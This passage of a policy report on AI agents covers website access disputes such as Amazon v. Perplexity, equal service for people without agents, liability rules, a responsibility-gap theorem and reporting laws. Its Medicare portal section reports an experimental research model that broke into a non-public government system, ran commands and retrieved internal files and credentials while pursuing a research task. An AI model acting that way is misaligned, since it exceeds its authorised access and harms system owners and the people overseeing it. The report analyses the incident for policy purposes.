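None of this helps a consumer whose agent is blocked from the sites it needs to use. The leading dispute over access is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from a user's Amazon account. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that the company had disguised Comet's activity as Google Chrome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify the agent and block it.

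Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American law against hacking) and a similar Californian law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had.

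The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the agent is only a tool. The judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Civil-liberties groups had argued against Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. But the ruling covers only access under the hacking laws and the facts of this case, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

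Amazon tried again to restore the ban and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case has therefore moved from whether an agent is an intruder to whether customers and companies must follow Amazon's conditions. The August ruling doesn't decide that question or require any website to let an agent in.

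Amazon has begun to block Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions customers had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

Amazon argues that a company offering to buy from another business should do so openly and respect a refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It says that Meta's Muse assistant doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at the launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages, but this is a weaker reason to block them, since many customers may use an agent to avoid being steered. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026)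 describes the dispute as part of a wider contest over who will control the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer.

In comments on the August ruling that accompany McCarthy's account, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems whichever side wins. He says websites need some power to block access to fend off attacks, but will claim more than they need. If every site could set its own conditions for agents, people could unknowingly break a contract by sending an agent to do a task.

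It seems reasonable to require agents to identify themselves, but websites could then block any that do, which would give providers a motive to disguise their agents. The requirement would work better alongside a limit on refusals. A dominant website could refuse an agent for handling passwords insecurely or sending too much traffic, but not merely for being an agent. Smaller shops could have more freedom to refuse agents, since their customers can go elsewhere.

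Public bodies have the weakest case for blocking all agents, because nobody can claim housing support from a rival agency. They can instead limit how many requests an agent makes per minute, require the claimant's confirmation and suspend an agent that keeps sending false information. If they suspend one, they should tell the claimants it was acting for and keep their claims in the queue.

### People without an agent

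The blog Educated Guesswork points out that executives routinely have personal assistants but most people can't afford one, so an agent at $100 a month could improve many lives. Someone on housing support, though, can't afford $1,200 a year. Some people who could afford an agent don't want one, whatever its safeguards.

DRCF expects agents to reduce digital inequality in some ways and increase it in others. They could read forms aloud, translate them and simplify the steps, which would help disabled people and those with limited English. But speech recognition still works poorly on some disabled people's speech, and language models work less well in languages with little written material. People may also feel pressured to use an agent because everyone else does, and may forget how to deal with services themselves.

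A service should stay open by phone, on paper and in person, with the same deadlines, rights and price. Some rules that look neutral will still favour agents. If a town offers 500 insulation grants to whoever applies first, agents could claim them all before a pensioner applying without one has found the form. The town could instead accept applications for two weeks and then choose by need, or draw lots among applicants with equal need.

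The accounts may also make a useful counter look wasteful. Suppose a counter costs €200,000 a year and handles 10,000 visits, or €20 each. If 8,000 of those visits move to agents, each remaining visit costs €100, although the town's spending hasn't changed. A manager who looks only at the cost per visit would close the counter just when the people still using it have no other way to get the service. Staff could instead spend more time with each visitor, or a trained staff member could operate an agent for the visitor while they watch.

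The office can record which route each claim came through to find out whether it is treating people equally. Every three months it should compare the routes by how long eligible people waited, how many claims it approved and how many people gave up partway through. If eligible people who apply at the counter wait nine weeks and those who use agents wait four, the office should move staff to the counter's claims before it makes anything else easier for agents.

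## Deciding who answers when an agent causes harm

Someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know who has to pay and how to prove the claim. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Few liability rules mention AI agents, so courts mostly apply older rules about contracts, carelessness and faulty products.

### One message, four cancelled appointments

Ruth, an invented patient in an EU country, pays a private clinic for a monthly injection that protects her sight. In March 2027 she tells the clinic's booking agent that she can't come on Tuesday and asks it to cancel her appointment. The agent cancels that appointment and the next three, because its software treats repeat bookings as a series. It replies, "Your appointment is cancelled."

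In April, Ruth arrives for her next injection and finds she has no booking. The first free slot is in late May, and by then she has permanently lost some sight in one eye. She has also spent €60 on a wasted journey and €900 on extra treatment.

Ruth, the user, gave a clear instruction about one appointment, so she probably did nothing wrong. If the clinic had emailed her four cancellation notices and she had ignored them, a court might reduce her compensation, say from €20,000 to €16,000. If her own agent had misread her message and cancelled all four bookings, the clinic could argue that it had reasonably relied on a message from her side, and she might have to claim against the company that supplied her agent.

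The **deployer** is the clinic, which chose to let an agent cancel appointments and is the only party with a duty to treat Ruth. It could have required her confirmation before the agent cancelled more than one booking, and checked each week for patients who were due an injection but had none booked. Without such precautions, it would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

One company built the booking software on another company's language model. Ruth would have a good claim against the software company if other clinics had already reported the fault and the company hadn't fixed it. Her claim against the model's developer is weaker, because the fault was in how the booking software grouped appointments.

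The clinic may pay Ruth and then try to recover the money from the software company. But if their contract caps the company's liability at one year's fees, or €3,000, the clinic must cover the other €17,000 of a €20,000 claim. A deployer should therefore negotiate that cap before the agent starts work.

### The evidence Ruth needs

Ruth has to show what the agent did, what she lost and that the first caused the second. She needs:

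- a screenshot of her message and the agent's reply
- a letter or calendar entry showing all four bookings
- the clinic's log of the cancellations, with the software version and the agent's authority
- receipts for the €960
- a doctor's opinion on how much sight she would have kept with the April injection

The medical opinion may be the hardest to get, because Ruth cancelled the March injection herself and the clinic can argue that the damage had already begun. The log is easier to get, because EU data protection law generally entitles her to a copy of her personal data within a month. She should ask the clinic in writing to preserve it, since companies often delete logs on a schedule. If the clinic keeps the kind of signed receipts described earlier, they will contain most of what she needs.

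### Four legal routes

| Route | Whom Ruth can claim against | What she has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The clinic | It promised a service and didn't provide it | The contract may limit what she can recover |
| Negligence | The clinic or a developer | Carelessness caused her harm | The proof is often inside the software |
| Consumer law | Usually the clinic | The service, a statement or a contract term broke the rules | Rights differ between countries |
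| Product liability | A developer | A defective product caused her injury | It doesn't cover every kind of loss |

**Contract.** The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even when no person reviewed their actions. It treats such a program as a tool, so the person or company using it is bound. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct the mistake. These rules suit software that follows a fixed script, but it is less clear how they apply to an agent that agrees to terms its user never considered.

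**Negligence** depends on whether a person or company took reasonable care, so nobody has to decide whether the agent itself was careless. Ruth could argue that the clinic tested the agent badly, gave it too much authority or ignored earlier complaints. If the clinic did everything a sensible clinic would do, her claim would probably fail even though the agent went wrong.

Consumer law in many countries requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and not to mislead customers. It also limits the liability a business can exclude in its standard terms, so a disclaimer such as "our assistant may make mistakes" is unlikely to protect the clinic from a personal injury claim.

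### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later rulings

The best-known early ruling concerns wrong information given by an Air Canada chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

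In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, after finding that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

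Much of the case depended on what evidence each side produced. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers therefore accepted the fare that Moffatt said an employee had quoted by phone. If the clinic failed to produce its log, Ruth could likewise argue that her account should be accepted.

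The ruling is a weak precedent. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. The case also concerned a wrong statement, which is easier to fit into existing law than an action such as a cancellation.

Later American cases involve systems closer to agents, but they don't settle Ruth's question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant sue a supplier of hiring software on the theory that the supplier acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a much larger group. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another federal court allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to go ahead in 2025, but the parties later agreed to settle. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent treated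 the agent as the user's tool, but only under the hacking laws. No prominent ruling seems to have decided who pays when a business's agent takes a mistaken action that injures a customer.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has made it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law.

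The European Parliament and Council's adopted text, *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems. Developers are liable for defects even if they weren't careless. They can remain liable after the sale, because the product stays within their control for as long as they can supply updates. Free software that isn't supplied as part of a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

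The directive covers only some losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Ruth's damaged sight, and treatment or lost income that results from it | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor has certified | Yes |
| A person's private files that an agent destroys | Yes, unless they can be restored at no cost |
| Files used for work, even partly | No |
| Ruth's €60 journey, if her sight is unharmed | No |
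| The café owner's €3,000 for tables, bought because of a faulty permit | No |

Most mistakes by office agents probably cost people money without injuring them or damaging their property. The directive calls this "pure economic loss" and leaves it to other laws, so Moffatt couldn't have used the directive to recover the price of a flight.

The rules on evidence may help Ruth more than not having to prove fault. If she can make a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and Ruth shows that it is likely. But she still has to show that the agent fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, and one mistake may not be enough.

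A claim against a deployer that only uses the agent will usually depend on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI but withdrew it in February 2025, according to the legal publisher Lexis+. An agent sold before 9 December 2026 remains under the 1985 rules, which leave it unclear whether software is a product, though a substantial update might bring the agent under the new rules.

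### Whether agents create a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think missing laws are only part of the problem. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because we normally hold people responsible for what they can predict and control, and nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills civilians, the programmer may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

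In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four gaps, and Ruth could face any of them. A culpability gap arises if nobody at the clinic deserves blame. A moral accountability gap arises if no employee can explain to her why the agent did it, and a public accountability gap if the health authority can't get an explanation on the public's behalf. An active responsibility gap arises if nobody ever thought it was their job to prevent such mistakes. Compensation fixes none of these, though better records and a named owner would help with most of them.

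The usual reply is that the clinic chose to delegate. It may not have foreseen this particular cancellation, but it knew that an agent with access to the calendar could cancel the wrong appointment, and it benefited from the saved staff time. Dog owners and companies that employ drivers often have to pay for harm they neither intended nor predicted in detail, and few people think this requires a new theory of responsibility.

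This reply is convincing about compensation, explanation and repair, but less so about blame. If the clinic had tested the agent thoroughly, limited its authority and checked its work, it might owe Ruth money without deserving moral criticism. The same happens when a careful surgeon has a bad result, though some people will find this unsatisfying.

Closing the gap by blaming whichever human is available would be worse. If the clinic blamed a receptionist who had 54 seconds to approve each batch of cancellations, it could punish someone, but the managers who set the workload would escape blame.

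### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) set out to prove that, beyond a certain level of autonomy, nobody can assign responsibility properly. Their theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence each other in a loop, as when an agent proposes a schedule, a receptionist changes it, and the agent adapts to the change.

They require any fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

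1. Only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one participant's share is big enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

They then score each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1. The score multiplies the share of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer. Call the lowest score in the loop Λ. Under the model's assumptions, nobody in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. With n participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most

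n × (1 − Λ)

If the maximum shares of responsibility that participants can bear add up to less than 100%, some responsibility is left over. This happens when Λ exceeds the "horizon" of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of participants. In a loop of three, the horizon is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 30%, which leaves 10% that nobody can bear. More audits don't help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

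The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent decides for itself, that the feedback in the loop settles into one stable pattern, and that participants can foresee an outcome if and only if they influence it.

#### Whether real organisations meet the conditions

Tibebu and Shemtaga haven't measured any real organisation, and most of their invented examples fall below the horizon. A hospital with five doctors and three AI agents scores 0.175, and a trading firm with ten people and eight agents scores 0.621, both against a horizon of 0.67. The trading firm exceeds the horizon only when the researchers raise its agents' autonomy. A government office has no horizon because its officials review the AI's output but the AI doesn't respond to them. The researchers also simulated 3,000 groups to test the model's consistency, but this didn't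 test whether it describes real workplaces.

Data on coding agents suggest that real scores are low. The paper proposes estimating part of the score from past approvals. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, so at most about 3% of those actions would count as outside human approval. The score for a user and one agent could then be no higher than 0.03, which is below the horizon of 0.5 for that pair. Tired users approve things they shouldn't, but even a tenfold error would raise that limit only to 0.3. Agents that never ask for approval could score higher.

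The second condition is a bigger problem than the measurements. Someone who drives drunk may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian on a given trip, so under this rule the driver could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility for a death. But courts ask whether a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm, and a small probability can be enough.

The condition can fail even without AI. Suppose three clerks run the clinic's calendar and sort each day's results into four types: no errors, a wrong date, a lost booking and a double booking. Each clerk's probabilities for the four types add up to 1, so the three clerks' probabilities add up to 3. The average total per type is therefore 0.75, so for at least one type the shares can't reach 100%. The paper's claim that fair divisions exist below the horizon depends on the assumption that the participants' probabilities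 for an outcome add up to at least 1.

The law has other ways to assign responsibility. An employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer didn't foresee it, and a court can make each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility across a group. Their theorem is best read as a warning against blaming individuals strictly in proportion to what they could foresee. It doesn't rule out holding a clinic or a developer responsible for its agents.

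### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an agent entered a government system without permission. OpenAI was easy to identify as the company responsible because it had trained the agent, given it the task and run it. The difficulties were finding out what had happened and deciding whether any law applied.

Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports OpenAI's account of the incident. During internal training and evaluation, the company asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model was not meant for release and lacked some of the safeguards in public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It then ran commands and retrieved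 internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI told the government almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing old training runs | 54 |
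| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found it during a daily check almost 36 hours later and spent the next few days confirming the fault. Neither the agency's monitoring nor OpenAI's seems to have raised the alarm in June.

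The first report was also incomplete. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. By the end of the month, according to Gibson, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early report is still useful, but the recipient should treat it as provisional.

OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems.

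The government also reviewed its own role. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, and that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, not for cases like this. It recommended considering mandatory reporting with deadlines.

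The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government announced plans on 10 November for a new regulator and compulsory reporting of AI breaches. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

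The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it developed a model that caused harm and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Hacking offences usually require intent, which is hard to establish when nobody at the company wanted the agent to break in. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, he didn't answer directly.

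### Whether reporting laws would have covered it

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
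| Who gets the report | The state's emergency office | State authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Would it cover the Medicare breach? | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful |

California's law covers "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. An agent that copies files from a statistics portal doesn't fit any of these categories. New York gives companies less time to report incidents, but its law is based largely on California's and probably has the same gap.

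The EU's rules are broader, and the accompanying code of practice mentions cyberattacks. However, the duty applies to models on the EU market, and this one was an internal experimental model that entered a computer in Australia. A separate duty covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, but a model doing research on medical spending probably isn't one.

Even if one of the three laws had covered the breach, it might not have helped Canberra much. OpenAI would have reported to officials in California, New York or the EU, and none of the laws clearly requires a company to tell the organisation its agent broke into. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed one.

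Short deadlines also have a limited effect, because the clock usually starts when the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have saved 26 of the 92 days and a 15-day rule would have saved 14. The longest delay, 54 days, came before that date. Australia's law should therefore require companies to check the logs of powerful agents within a fixed time and to notify the affected organisation directly. Agencies also need a contact point that someone monitors at weekends.

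### Strict liability, fault and insurance

Reporting reveals harm, but lawmakers still have to decide who pays for it. Under *fault-based liability*, the clinic pays only if it was careless, while under *strict liability* it pays whenever its agent causes the harm.

Suppose the clinic's agent saves €25,000 a year in staff time but makes ten harmful mistakes, each costing patients €5,000 on average. A confirmation step would cost €20,000 a year and prevent eight of those mistakes. Any court that knew these figures would call it careless to leave the step out.

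| Per year | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's cost without the step | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Clinic's cost with the step | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Losses that patients bear, with the step | €10,000 | None |
| Clinic's gain from the agent, with the step | €5,000 | A loss of €5,000 |

**Care.** Both rules give the clinic a reason to add the step, as long as patients can prove their claims. If only three in ten could prove carelessness, the clinic would expect to pay €15,000 without the step, so leaving it out would be cheaper. Claims are easier to prove under strict liability because patients don't have to show what the clinic should have done differently.

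**Compensation.** Under the fault rule, a careful clinic owes nothing for the two remaining mistakes, so two patients a year bear their own losses, whereas strict liability entitles them to compensation.

**Adoption.** Strict liability makes this agent unprofitable. That is the right result if the agent costs society more than it saves, but it could be wrong if patients also gain from being able to change appointments at midnight. If clerks made three harmful mistakes a year and clinics had to pay only for the careless ones, a clinic could also save money by going back to clerks, even though more patients would be harmed. Making clinics pay for wrongly cancelled appointments, whether a clerk or an agent cancelled them, would avoid this.

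Neither rule helps if the company that owes the money can't pay. A start-up with €100,000 in the bank can't compensate patients for €2 million of harm, and it has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns. *Compulsory insurance* deals with this, as it does for cars. It can also encourage care if insurers charge less to clinics that test their agents, although a fully insured clinic has less reason to be careful. If the clinic has to pay the first part of each loss itself, known as an excess, it keeps some of that incentive.

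Agents are harder to insure than drivers because many agents run on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €1 million a year and will rarely pay much more than twice that. If one faulty update can hit every clinic at once, the average is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing €100 million. It would have to charge much more or cap its payouts, and a government might have to cover losses above the cap.

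For injuries like Ruth's, strict liability for the deployer with compulsory insurance seems best. Ruth can easily identify the clinic but may never find out which developer caused the fault. The clinic or its insurer can then pursue the developer, unless the supply contract caps the claim at €3,000. Most people in the Global Dialogues also wanted automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes, which would work similarly for small sums. For agents that sort post or draft letters, fault-based liability is probably enough, since compulsory insurance could cost more than the harm it covers.

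Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A clinic should therefore ask its insurer in writing, without waiting for a new law, whether it is covered if an agent wrongly cancels an injection.
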